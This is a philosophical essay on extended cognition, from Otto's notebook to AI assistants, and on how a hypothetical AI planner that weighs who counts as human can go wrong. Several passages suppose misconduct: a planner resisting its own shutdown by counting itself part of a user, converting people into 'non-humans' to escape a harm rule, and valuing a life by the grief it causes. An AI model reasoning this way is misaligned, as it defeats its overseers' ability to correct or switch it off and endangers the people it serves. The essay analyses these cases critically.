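Implants, prostheses and edited genes all change the body or something attached to it. A notebook carried in a pocket does not, and the four biological tests do not cover it. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, a claim they call extended cognition. If they are right, a planner that erases the notebook is interfering with a person as well as an object.

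### Otto and Inga

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. To check whether a shape will fit, a player can imagine turning it, which takes about a second for a quarter turn, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be as much a part of thinking as ordinary imagination. The button does the same work, and the dispute is over whether the only obvious difference, its location outside the skull, matters.

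Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle: if part of the world does something people would readily accept as thinking if it happened inside the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

In their best-known example, Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she thought about it, just as people have beliefs about where they live while they are asleep. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that this belief was partly in his notebook.

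Clark and Chalmers think it is needlessly complicated to say that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address, and Otto uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory. They also imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and who therefore walks to 51st Street. Since the two brains are the same, Clark and Chalmers locate the difference between the men's beliefs in their notebooks.

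Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the shower or in the dark. Similarly, a surgeon could damage Inga's memory, and she can't use it while asleep or very drunk. Unlike Inga, Otto has to look at a page. Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and that this hardly stops them from being memories.

They identify four features that make the notebook a good candidate:

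- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant
- he can get at the information without difficulty
- he automatically accepts what he finds there
- he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether information must have been consciously accepted in the past to count as a belief, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them. The features they rely on also come in degrees, so some cases have no definite answer. They leave conscious experience out of their argument. It may depend only on the brain, and nothing in Otto's story suggests that the notebook feels anything.

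### Connected to a mind or part of it

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that two things can be closely connected without one being part of the other. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical where the two meet, but the nerve isn't part of the muscle. Otto's constant use of his notebook therefore can't by itself make it part of his memory.

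They argue that whether it is part of his memory depends on the nature of the process inside it. They propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from a convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street because English speakers use them that way, but no convention determines what the firing of a group of neurons means. They add that brains process information differently from DVD players, cameras and other devices, which also differ greatly from one another. They doubt that a science of brains combined with tools would find any general laws, because it would have to cover such a mixture of processes.

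Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, replaces the pencil with a neuron in a monkey's visual system. It would be silly to say that the neuron thinks it sees a spiral, yet it is part of a system that does see one. Similarly, the notebook doesn't have to think to be part of a system that thinks. Clark also denies that every connection is enough, which is why he and Chalmers spent much of their article on the conditions a connection must meet.

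This rules out the pencil, but it doesn't show that the notebook is part of Otto. His glasses are also always at hand, and he trusts them. The notebook differs from the glasses because its contents guide his actions as a memory would. The dispute is therefore about whether anything that does the job of a memory counts as one, or whether it must also do that job in something like the way a brain does.

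The requirement about meaning doesn't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, which get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how a mental image of them gets its meaning. They point out that nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but that doesn't make the content of the mental picture a convention. This answer seems fair, but Adams and Aizawa also allow that some elements of a thought process may lack content that doesn't depend on convention, as long as the process has some. When Otto looks up an address, his brain contains plenty of that content, so the notebook could be one of the elements without it.

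In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher take a position in between. They reject the charge of a fallacy, but hold that a mind spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its contents mean. Otto might meet this requirement if he corrects the notebook whenever an address turns out to be wrong.

Defenders and critics of the extended mind partly agree. Piredda (2017), who defends the idea in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that the critics Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could logically extend beyond the body. Clark claims only that minds would extend in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine, and leaves open how often they do.

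### The problem of the telephone directory

If a notebook can be part of a mind, it is hard to say where the mind stops. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, imagines Otto with a telephone and a directory service. The operator is always there, Otto can reach her easily, and he accepts whatever number she gives him. Under the first three conditions, Otto already has a true belief about the telephone number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of. Rupert finds this absurd, and it would be more absurd today because the same reasoning could apply to much of the web.

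Requiring past acceptance solves the problem, because Otto has never thought about most of those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the organism. Rupert argues that if everything outside depends on it, the organism does have a special status, and it seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that he is partly made of it.

Rupert considers two ways to avoid this. Clark suggested elsewhere that the resource must be tailored to the person, but a king could order his subjects to compile a directory just for him and still not know the numbers in it. The philosopher William Lycan suggested that the person must have caused the entries to exist, but Rupert answers that someone can fill an enormous database by pressing one key.

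A defender of extended cognition can also concede that the organism has a special status, since a mind could have a centre inside the head and further parts outside it. Rupert agrees that this is consistent, but thinks it removes the reason to prefer extended cognition to a less radical view called embedded cognition. On that view, people rely heavily on things around them when they think, but those things remain tools. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* draws a similar distinction: supporters of the extended mind, unlike supporters of embedded cognition, count some of the surroundings as literal parts of the mind.

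Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He could build a detailed mental picture of the room and compare each object with his memory of her face, but it is much easier to look for the one thing that moves. The layout of the room saves him a lot of mental work, but few people would be tempted to call the room part of his mind. Rupert also observes that historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, and that this doesn't make the economy part of the invasion.

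Rupert thinks that notebooks and memories differ too much for psychologists to study them as one kind of thing. In conversation, people keep track of what everyone has said quickly enough to answer at once. Someone who had to write notes and leaf through them would be too slow to keep up. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated a similar objection with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory is only slowly connected to the rest of her brain. She still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, though she takes longer to recall it.

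Both points seem right. Slowness alone doesn't stop something from being a memory, but a psychologist explaining conversation needs to distinguish paper from neurons, while a biographer explaining why Otto turned into 53rd Street does not. Since supporters and critics agree on how much Otto relies on the notebook, choosing between their views partly depends on which classification is more useful.

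### A phone, a shared document and an AI assistant

Suppose a woman keeps her friends' numbers on her phone. She typed them in herself, never leaves home without the phone and trusts a number when it appears. Her contact list meets all four conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. A flat battery doesn't disqualify the list, just as sleep doesn't disqualify her own memory.

The rest of the phone meets the conditions less well. Her photographs may qualify in part. New Scientist cites a 2018 study as evidence that museum visitors who photograph objects rely on their phones to remember them. But a news site she hasn't read and a map of a city she has never visited both fail the test of past acceptance. If she rarely opens her calendar before agreeing to a meeting, the calendar fails the first condition. Whether the phone is part of her mind is therefore too broad a question, because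 the answer may differ from file to file. Clark and Chalmers similarly allowed that certain files on a computer might count but doubted that the internet would.

A shared document is a harder case. Suppose a woman and five colleagues keep their project schedule in a shared document. She consults it before every deadline, can open it in seconds and wrote half of it herself. If she accepts whatever it contains, a colleague can move a deadline while she is asleep and change what she supposedly believes. Clark and Chalmers raised a similar puzzle about tampering with Otto's notebook and left it open. If belief requires past acceptance, the new date doesn't count as her belief until she has read it. If she checks for changes each time, as a sensible person would, she no longer accepts the contents automatically.

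The shared schedule also belongs equally to six people, so it doesn't fit easily into an account of any one mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes extended cognition, which concerns one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how people and their tools divide the work. The standard example of distributed cognition is a crew navigating a large ship, where no sailor does the whole calculation. The shared schedule seems closer to the crew's navigation than to Otto's notebook. However, Clark and Chalmers suggest that a mind could also extend into another person, with one partner in an unusually interdependent couple playing the role of the notebook for the other.

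An AI assistant stores information and also generates new text. If a man tells his assistant about his allergies and it reminds him of them at restaurants, that record works like Otto's notebook. But when he asks for advice about a contract, the assistant produces sentences that neither he nor anyone else has ever accepted. The assistant can meet the criteria of constant use and easy access, but nearly everything it does beyond storage fails the criterion of past acceptance.

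Under the condition of automatic trust, an assistant remains a tool for someone who checks every answer against other sources, but it has a better claim to be part of the mind of someone who believes whatever is on the screen. Although this would be terrible advice on how to use an assistant, it may be a correct description of how minds work, because people don't normally check their own memories against other sources either.

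Clark expects personalised AI to become an ordinary part of people's minds. Downes, who writes about online learning, quotes an interview in which Clark says this depends on the outside information being "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows. Clark also told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries that people who rely on generative AI will be vulnerable if the service goes down.

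Others think an AI assistant that does the reasoning is different in kind from a notebook. Nyholm (2023) contrasts AI that extends people's minds with AI that merely lets them behave in artificially intelligent ways. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that such tools may replace students' thinking instead of adding to it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for drawing and writing with generative AI, between what a person intends and what merely extends her abilities. In a forum comment, vazquez nunez, who has written about AI among players of the board game Go, counts personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but thinks relying on a Go program is meaningfully different.

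The distinction these writers draw is useful, but it doesn't quite match the difference between notebooks and AI. A pocket calculator also does work that its owner might be unable to do, and Clark and Chalmers included one. An AI assistant differs in how much it can determine without its user noticing, such as which facts the user sees and which options are left out.

### Treating AI as part of the self

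In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) apply extended cognition to AI safety. They argue that designers should treat a person and an AI that works closely with her as one cognitive system, and try to make that whole system safe instead of only constraining the AI from outside. The person would keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, the AI would search for patterns and combine information, and each would limit the other. They call this co-regulation. They reason that an AI that filters what a person sees shapes her thinking before she starts to deliberate, so supervising its answers comes too late.

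The evidence cited includes Spotify's yearly summaries of what people listened to, which users accept as descriptions of themselves. Other examples are mood trackers, therapy chatbots, predictive text and devices that show patients their own brain activity to help them control their attention. In the cited research on automation bias, people who rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations become worse at noticing its errors.

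These examples are good evidence that software influences how people think and see themselves, but much weaker evidence that it is part of them, because a persuasive friend or a horoscope can have the same influence. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its central ideas are still hard to measure.

One measure they suggest is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's over repeated interactions. This is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other:

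$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here *X* is the AI's suggestion and *Y* is what the person does. Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to turn left at half the junctions and right at the other half, and she always obeys. The result is 1 bit per junction, the highest possible value for a choice between two options. It is also 1 bit if she always does the opposite, or if the app has learnt her favourite route and suggests whatever she was going to do anyway. The measure detects a close connection between the suggestions and her actions, but it can't show which determines the other. Adams and Aizawa's objection about coupling applies to it almost word for word.

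A second suggested measure is how often the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. This would distinguish the obedient driver from the stubborn one, but not from the one whose app had learnt her route.

### Who controls the combined system

In a 2023 online forum discussion, "cyborgism" referred to a way of doing research in which a person and a language model write together. The model is a base model, which only predicts how a text might continue and hasn't had the further training that makes a chat assistant. It offers several continuations, and the person keeps one or writes her own, then asks for more. The main dispute in the discussion was whether the person was leading the model or following it.

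Supporters of the proposal claimed that the human remains in control because a base model predicts text without steering it towards any outcome, so only her preferences give the work a direction. One critic objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. A supporter agreed that answering this was critical to making the method work. Someone in the same discussion suggested that a failure might look less like a struggle between human and machine than like new goals that neither had before.

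A sympathetic participant thought the claim about steering was important but false unless qualified, since the model also steers whenever it generates the options. Personal experience didn't settle the matter. One participant felt most fully themselves when mixing their thoughts with an AI's. Another remembered the barrier between thoughts and generated text disappearing, and warned that this left people open to being hurt by what the model's characters said.

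Both sides have a point. If the model offers a writer four continuations at each step, she can develop a text of 20 steps in $4^{20}$ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, so her small choices give her great influence over the result. But if all four continuations rest on the same mistaken assumption, her text will contain the mistake unless she notices it and writes something else.

We can judge a writer's control over a text by asking whether it would have come out differently if she had wanted something different, and whether she could have noticed and reversed a change she didn't want. These questions are more informative than the number of choices or her feeling of being in charge, neither of which is a reliable sign of control. By this test, a writer could have control when a tool produces most of the words, and lack it when a tool only suggests the next topic.

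The supporters' argument also covers fewer tools than it might seem to. The proposal itself warned that the training used for chat assistants makes models more goal-directed and gives them preferences users can't see. Most people who work with AI today use models trained this way, so they can't assume that they alone direct the work.

When it is unclear whether a person controlled an instruction she wrote with a language model, a planner has reason to ask her to confirm it, as with a speech decoder, but no reason to doubt that she is human. If she has lost control of her work to the model, she needs the planner's protection more, if anything.

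### What the argument leaves unchanged

Extended cognition doesn't make a notebook human. If the notebook is part of Otto, it is a part like his kidney, which isn't a human being either. Extended cognition also doesn't make Otto less human, since he has $h=1$ before he buys the notebook, while he uses it and after he loses it.

A planner could still apply a membership test to the wrong object. Clark and Chalmers think Otto himself is best seen as an extended system, made up of an organism and its outside resources. A man together with a notebook isn't a living organism, so a planner that applied the organism test to the whole system might conclude that Otto fails the test. It should apply the test to the organism alone and ask separately what else belongs to him.

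This order suits most supporters of extended cognition. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human cognition "is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". It also explores the reverse, in which a machine is at the centre and people online contribute to its thinking. Even if that description is accurate, those people are still human, and their contribution doesn't justify regarding them as the machine's components.

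### Whether wiping the notebook is an injury

Clark and Chalmers say very little about harm, but near the end of their article they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the same way as interfering with the person. Suppose a planner wipes Otto's notebook clean to reuse the paper. The table compares this case with some variations.

| What the planner does | If the notebook is part of Otto | If Otto only depends on it |
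|---|---|---|
| Wipes the only copy | He loses part of his memory and can't find his way around | He can't find his way around |
| Wipes it at night and restores every word before he wakes | He loses part of his memory for a few hours | He loses nothing |
| Changes "53rd Street" to "51st Street" | The planner has tampered with his memory | The planner has deceived him |
| Wipes it and provides a companion who answers his questions equally well | He loses part of his memory and gains a substitute | He may be no worse off |
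| Wipes a notebook he stopped using years ago | He loses an old possession | He loses an old possession |

On either view, wiping the only copy is a serious harm. A critic of extended cognition can estimate it from what Otto will no longer be able to do. If $p_k$ is the chance that he will need entry *k*, and $c_k$ is how much worse off he will be without it, the effect is

$$e_{\text{Otto}}=-\Bigl(m+\sum_k p_k c_k\Bigr)$$

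with *m* set to 0. The times of his medication contribute a great deal to the sum and the address of a museum rather little. A supporter of extended cognition adds a positive *m* for the loss of part of himself, over and above its consequences.

It is hard to say how large *m* should be. If someone drugged Inga without asking and made her forget the location of a museum she never wanted to visit again, the forgetting would hardly matter, but she would have good reason to be angry about being drugged. Otto would also have good reason to be angry if someone secretly wiped and restored his notebook, even if it is only a possession, because he relies on it and didn't agree to the interference. If the notebook contained his last notes about his late wife, losing them would be terrible, and a critic can include his grief in $c_k$. The dependence view therefore explains most of what makes the act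 wrong, including much of what first seems to require a positive *m*.

The two views differ more if the planner follows a rule never to injure a human, because that rule protects Otto's notebook only if it is part of him. As with prostheses, a rule against taking away people's abilities would protect the notebook under either view.

Counting tools as parts of people also creates problems. If a shared schedule is part of each of the six colleagues who use it, one who deletes a paragraph might be injuring the other five. If an AI assistant is part of its users, a company that replaces an old model might be performing surgery on all of them. Some users would suffer from the change, and a planner should count that harm, but doing so doesn't require classifying every software update as surgery.

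The problem is most serious when the planner is itself the assistant. Suppose a man has consulted it every day for years and trusts all its answers. If close and trusting use made it part of him, shutting it down would count as injuring a human, and a planner forbidden to allow such injuries would have a reason to resist. It might also treat its own conclusions as his wishes. On the dependence view, the planner has to count what he would lose if someone switched it off, such as his reminders and its advice. A replacement that provided them equally well would remove most of the loss, so the planner has a reason to help him prepare for the change and much less reason to prevent it.

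## What a planner gets wrong when it treats a cyborg as a non-human

A planner that gives a living person the value $h=0$ protects too little. A tissue test with a 99% threshold would lead it to make this mistake with a woman who has an artificial heart and whose body is 98.6% living tissue. This is more dangerous for the person concerned than the opposite mistake, in which the planner counts itself as part of a person and protects too much.

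Excluding her leads to several errors, and a planner can make some of them even when it has the right value for *h*.

| Error | Where it enters the calculation | Does the right value of *h* fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person scores zero | $h(i)=0$ multiplies the harm | Yes |
| The implant counts as spare equipment | The device appears as a resource, and its loss is missing from $e_i(p)$ | Only if the planner also prices the loss correctly |
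| The planner ignores the person's instructions and preferences | It obeys and learns from humans only | Mostly, but it still has to interpret them |
| The planner mispredicts how other people will react | The predictions behind everyone else's $e_j(p)$ | Not by itself |
| A population of enhanced people counts as extinct | The total of all the $h(i)$ falls to 0 | Yes |

### A power cut and an artificial heart

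Suppose a planner runs a town's electricity supply. It can cut the power to one street for two hours to replace a worn transformer, which would benefit the other residents by 10 units in total. A woman in the street has an artificial heart, and the machine that drives it is plugged into the wall. Her spare batteries have failed, so the cut would kill her, a loss of 1,000 units. The score of the cut is

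$$S(\text{cut})=10-1000\,h$$

and leaving the power on scores 0. If $h=1$, the cut scores −990 and the planner leaves the power on. If $h=0$, it scores 10 and the planner cuts the power. Its sensors may be working perfectly, and it may know exactly what will happen to her.

Now suppose the planner assigns probability *c* to her being human. The expected score of cutting the power is $10-1000c$, which is negative when *c* exceeds 1%. Even a planner that is 98% sure she isn't human should therefore leave the power on.

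Even less doubt is enough to change the planner's choice when a precaution lowers the score only slightly. If lending her a battery lowers the score by 1, cutting the power and lending the battery scores 9, whether or not she counts as human. A planner with $h=0$ still prefers to cut the power without lending the battery, which scores 10, but any planner with *c* above 0.1% would lend it.

The 1% threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so it rises with the gain. If cutting the power gained 500 units, the planner would spare her only if it were more than 50% confident that she was human. If it gained 2,000, the planner would cut the power even if it were certain she was human, because a simple sum lets many small benefits outweigh a life. Accounting for uncertainty about who is human can't fix this, but a rule against killing could.

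For a single decision, a planner with a 2% credence that the cyborg is human chooses the same as one that gives her a fixed weight of $h=0.02$. But the uncertain planner has a reason to look for evidence, and it will raise her weight to 1 if it becomes convinced that she is human. A fixed weight stays at 0.02 whatever the planner learns.

### An implant as spare equipment

Charities collect pacemakers from people who have died, and doctors sterilise them and implant them in patients who couldn't otherwise afford one. Suppose a planner looking for pacemakers for such a programme finds one at an undertaker's and another in the chest of a living woman to whom it assigns $h=0$. The only direct difference in its sum is the amount it subtracts for the operation to remove the woman's pacemaker. If a patient would gain 300 units from that pacemaker and the planner subtracts 5 for the operation, the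 plan scores 295. If the planner also counted the woman's loss of 1,000 units, the plan would score −705.

Even with $h=1$, a planner can mishandle devices whose loss is easier to overlook. A man's prosthetic leg stands beside his bed for eight hours a night, and its powered knee would fit another user's socket. A planner that manages a clinic's equipment might lend the knee to a night-shift worker, counting the worker's gain and subtracting a little for wear. It would leave out the owner's need to reach the bathroom during the night and the fact that nobody asked him before lending the knee.

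When surgeons removed Rita Leggett's seizure-warning implant, nobody doubted that she was human, but the loss still affected her for years. A planner that correctly identified every human could still decide to remove an implant like hers without predicting any lasting harm.

### Ignored orders and complaints

Suppose a planner that obeys only humans runs a man's house, and the man tells it through a brain-computer interface to keep the front door locked. The planner receives his instruction as text from a computer. If it treats him as human, it only has to check that the interface decoded the instruction correctly. If it treats him as a machine, it may log the instruction as a status message or block it as another system's attempt to take control of the door. Repeating the instruction won't help, because a machine that keeps sending the same command looks faulty or hostile.

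Excluding people with implants can also reverse a majority. Suppose a care home has 40 residents, 16 of them with implants, and a planner must decide whether to keep the night nurse. All 16 residents with implants want to keep her, as do 8 of the other 24, so the residents favour this by 24 to 16. A planner that counts only people without implants finds a majority of 16 to 8 against and cancels her shifts, even though the residents it ignored may well be the ones most likely to need her.

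The planner's designers might not notice the mistake, because they rely partly on complaints to find faults. If the planner discards complaints from people it regards as non-human, its records will show a satisfied population.

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which a conversation moderation model rated texts that mentioned disability as more toxic, and a sentiment model rated them as more negative. Such a filter could discard a disabled person's complaint because it mentions a wheelchair. Those models date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

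### How other people react

To score the power cut, the planner also has to predict how everyone else will respond. If it assumes they also see the woman as non-human, it will expect her daughter to react as if an appliance had broken. It might count this as a loss of 1 unit, when the daughter's grief should count for 200. It may also expect the electrician to carry out the cut, although he refuses when he learns who lives in the street.

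The daughter's grief alone turns the expected gain of 10 into a loss of 190, even if the planner still counts the woman herself as zero. The planner has done badly by its own standard, so it has a reason to improve its predictions.

Better predictions don't necessarily make the woman safe. A planner can learn that people regard her as human and still keep her at $h=0$, just as an atheist can predict when a believer will pray without sharing the belief. The planner then values her life at 200 units, the loss it assigns to her daughter's grief, and would kill her for a gain of 201. It would also have a reason to blame the death on a faulty device, because that might prevent a protest, though the daughter would still grieve. Whether a capable AI would correct $h$ itself is a separate question.

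### A treatment that adds ten years

So far *h* has stayed the same whatever the planner does. But a plan can change people's bodies and therefore change whether they qualify. To include this, let $w_i(p)$ be how much good life person *i* will have under plan *p*, and let *h* depend on the plan too:

$$S(p)=\sum_i h_i(p)\,w_i(p)$$

Suppose 100 people each have 30 years left to live, and an implant would raise this to 40. The planner doesn't count anyone who has the implant.

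| | Without the implant | With the implant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the people live | 3,000 | 4,000 | +1,000 |
| Years the planner counts | 3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |

The planner counts the treatment as a loss of 3,000 life-years and blocks it. It would give up as many as 2,999 years of other people's lives to stop the treatment, for instance by diverting money from an ordinary hospital. The patients' wishes would make no difference unless the objective included them separately.

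A small chance that she still counted was enough for the planner to save the woman in the power cut, but a small chance isn't enough for it to approve this treatment. If the planner has a credence of *c* that people with the implant still count, it expects to count $4000c$ life-years after the treatment, which exceeds 3,000 only if *c* is above 75%. At a credence of 50%, it would still refuse. Doubt led the planner to give some value to a woman it would otherwise ignore, whereas this treatment would lead it to discount people it now counts in full.

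A better repair is to set each person's status before comparing plans. Anyone who counts at the start keeps $h=1$ for life, whatever a plan does to their body, and the planner then calculates the correct gain of 1,000 life-years. But the designer still needs a rule for when a life has ended. If Schneider's worry about microchips is right, a patient could permanently lose consciousness while their body went on talking, and the planner would still count them as a living person.

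### Changing people to escape a rule

The same formula can give a planner a reason to make people non-human. Suppose a man is in such severe pain that the planner scores the rest of his life at −50. If it gives him an implant that disqualifies him as human, it stops counting his −50 and the total rises by 50, although he is in as much pain as before.

A rule against harming humans creates a similar loophole. In the earlier tissue-test example, a woman with both legs lost at mid-thigh and two 3 kg prostheses was 90.1% living tissue, just above the 90% threshold. Another 70 grams of prosthesis would put her below it. A planner could give her a new pair with larger batteries, which wouldn't injure her and might delight her. The rule would then no longer protect her.

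The planner may find this plan just by comparing enough plans and picking the one with the best score, without disliking her or setting out to cheat. Similarly, a firm with duties only to its employees finds it cheaper to hire contractors.

Other biological tests are harder to exploit. To make a person fail the genome test with a threshold of 0.5%, the planner would have to make about 31 million changes to the DNA in most of their cells. The planner can't change who a living person's parents were, so the descent test protects everyone alive who passes it. But a planner that ran fertility clinics could arrange for future children to come from synthesised genomes, and a strict descent test would exclude those children and their descendants.

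A designer could forbid any plan that changes someone's status as a human, but this would also block an implant that adds ten years of life. Fixing that status in advance is better, because a woman can then accept prosthetic legs and the planner still may not harm her afterwards. Children need the same protection from birth, however the planner arranged for them to be conceived.

### Enhanced people recorded as extinct

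If everyone adopted the life-extending implant, the planner's count of humans would fall to 0 while more than 8 billion people were still alive. A planner ordered to prevent human extinction might use force to stop people from getting the implant. If everyone got it anyway, every plan would score 0, and the planner would have no reason to prefer feeding people to letting them starve. If a thousand people refused the implant, the planner would value their smallest convenience above the lives of everyone else.

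Philosophers face a related problem when they discuss existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that what counts as such a risk depends on what kind of thing we are. We are biological organisms according to animalism, and minds according to the psychological approach.

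Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates until people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. They survive as thinking beings and might later return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to call this extinction, because the organisms lose too much continuity to persist. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and thinks they would do better to adopt the psychological approach.

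Sauchelli notes that the philosopher Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern in the mere fact that our descendants might evolve into another species. An animalist could agree by counting as human any organism with the right relation to *Homo sapiens*, such as common ancestry and culture. But this wouldn't help the people with replaced bodies, because according to animalism they are no longer the same organisms, and perhaps not organisms at all.

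The psychological approach also accounts for a catastrophe that biological tests miss. If our survival depends on continuous memory, an event that permanently broke everyone's chain of memories could end our existence while leaving every body alive. By all four biological tests, there would be as many humans as before.

Some versions of the psychological approach require a biological brain, while others require only the right pattern of mental activity. On the second view, some AI systems could in principle be among "us", and a world where only they survived might not count as our extinction. Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory of what we are, but doubts that current AI systems qualify, mainly because it is unclear whether digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness.

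The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli replies that anyone who bases policy on this kinship should first have a strong reason why it matters. This seems a little hasty, since people also care about their families without being able to say why. But it isn't clear that someone who cares about human bodies would stop caring about a friend who had replaced her body.

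Broad definitions of humanity also carry a danger. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explains it by distinguishing several kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. It becomes final extinction if no successors take our place. Normative extinction occurs if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

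Torres argues that many influential people in technology want to avoid final and normative extinction but would accept or even welcome terminal extinction. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace us and described himself as someone "who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) again accuses tech leaders of seeing replacement by digital posthumans as progress.

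Both articles are polemics that attribute a shared outlook to people with rather different views. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as writing that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed", which is very different from wanting anyone to die. Still, Torres is right that a broad definition can hide a disaster. In the table, one machine replaces each person who disappears, and each machine counts as one member of humanity under the broad definition, so the total stays the same.

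| What happens | Count under a strict tissue test | Count including successors | People alive today who die because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts extensive implants and lives on | Falls to 0 | Unchanged | None |
| Machines kill everyone and take their place | Falls to 0 | Unchanged | Everyone |
| People choose to have no more children, and machines take their place | Falls to 0 | Unchanged | None |
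| Everyone permanently loses all their memories | Unchanged | Unchanged | Everyone if people are minds, nobody if they are organisms |

Neither count distinguishes a world in which everyone has received medical implants from one in which machines have killed everyone. To tell them apart, the planner has to track what happens to each person. But this isn't enough either, because it wouldn't reveal a problem if people stopped having children and *Homo sapiens* disappeared without anyone dying early. Whether that would be a loss depends on what is valuable about having humans in the future, which a headcount can't determine.

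### Self-driving cars and unusual bodies

The planners in these examples are imaginary, but software in self-driving cars already has to identify people on the road. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, predicted that this software would fail for people who move in unusual ways. Her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy, pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He travels faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't follow a straight line. At crossings, a well-meaning stranger may grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement, and his speech makes it hard for him to explain.

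Treviranus doubted that machines would understand Adam any better. Developers often remove unusual cases from training data as noise so that the main patterns are easier to find, and those cases include people like him. Funktionsrätt Sverige's *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate* (2019), a set of slides, extends the criticism to all AI based on population data, which it calls "unprepared for the unexpected".

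DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, describes a test in which a researcher gave a self-driving car model images of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet and legs. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. DREDF presents this as anecdotal evidence, and a single case can't show how often such systems fail.

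In the best-known fatal case, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the investigation that Whittaker and colleagues describe, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", ending on "bicycle". It had classified a woman as the machine she was pushing, which is close to the planner's mistake of treating someone with an implant as equipment. But the bicycle may not have been the main cause, because the system also had trouble recognising pedestrians away from crossings.

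Whittaker and colleagues ask whether the car would have made the same mistake with someone in a wheelchair. They think a system will probably fail to recognise wheelchair users if its training data leave them out, which is a reasonable inference but not a measured result. Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026), in *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, nevertheless cite their report for the stronger claim that studies have shown self-driving systems often struggle to recognise wheelchair users.

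Ibrahimi and colleagues measured human attention by tracking the eye movements of 1,272 people online as they looked at scenarios involving self-driving cars. Participants consistently paid less attention to people with reduced mobility, specifically wheelchair users, than to other demographic groups, although they broadly supported fairness and diversity as values. A laboratory experiment with data science experts supported the findings. If the people who label training images also pay less attention to wheelchair users, they might pass this bias on to the software. But someone can look only briefly at a wheelchair user and still label the person correctly.

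Researchers have tested detectors more directly on other differences between pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often eight detectors miss pedestrians who are in different poses or partly hidden. It also examines whether the differences remain when the pedestrians appear at the same size in the image, and cites earlier work showing that detectors miss children more often than adults. Pose and hidden body parts probably affect the detection of wheelchair users too, because they sit lower and the chair may cover their legs. But these miss rates don't measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users, and the evidence about mobility aids is much weaker than the evidence about age.

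A pedestrian detector's overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect wheelchair users. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them but finds 99% of the others still finds 98% of all pedestrians.

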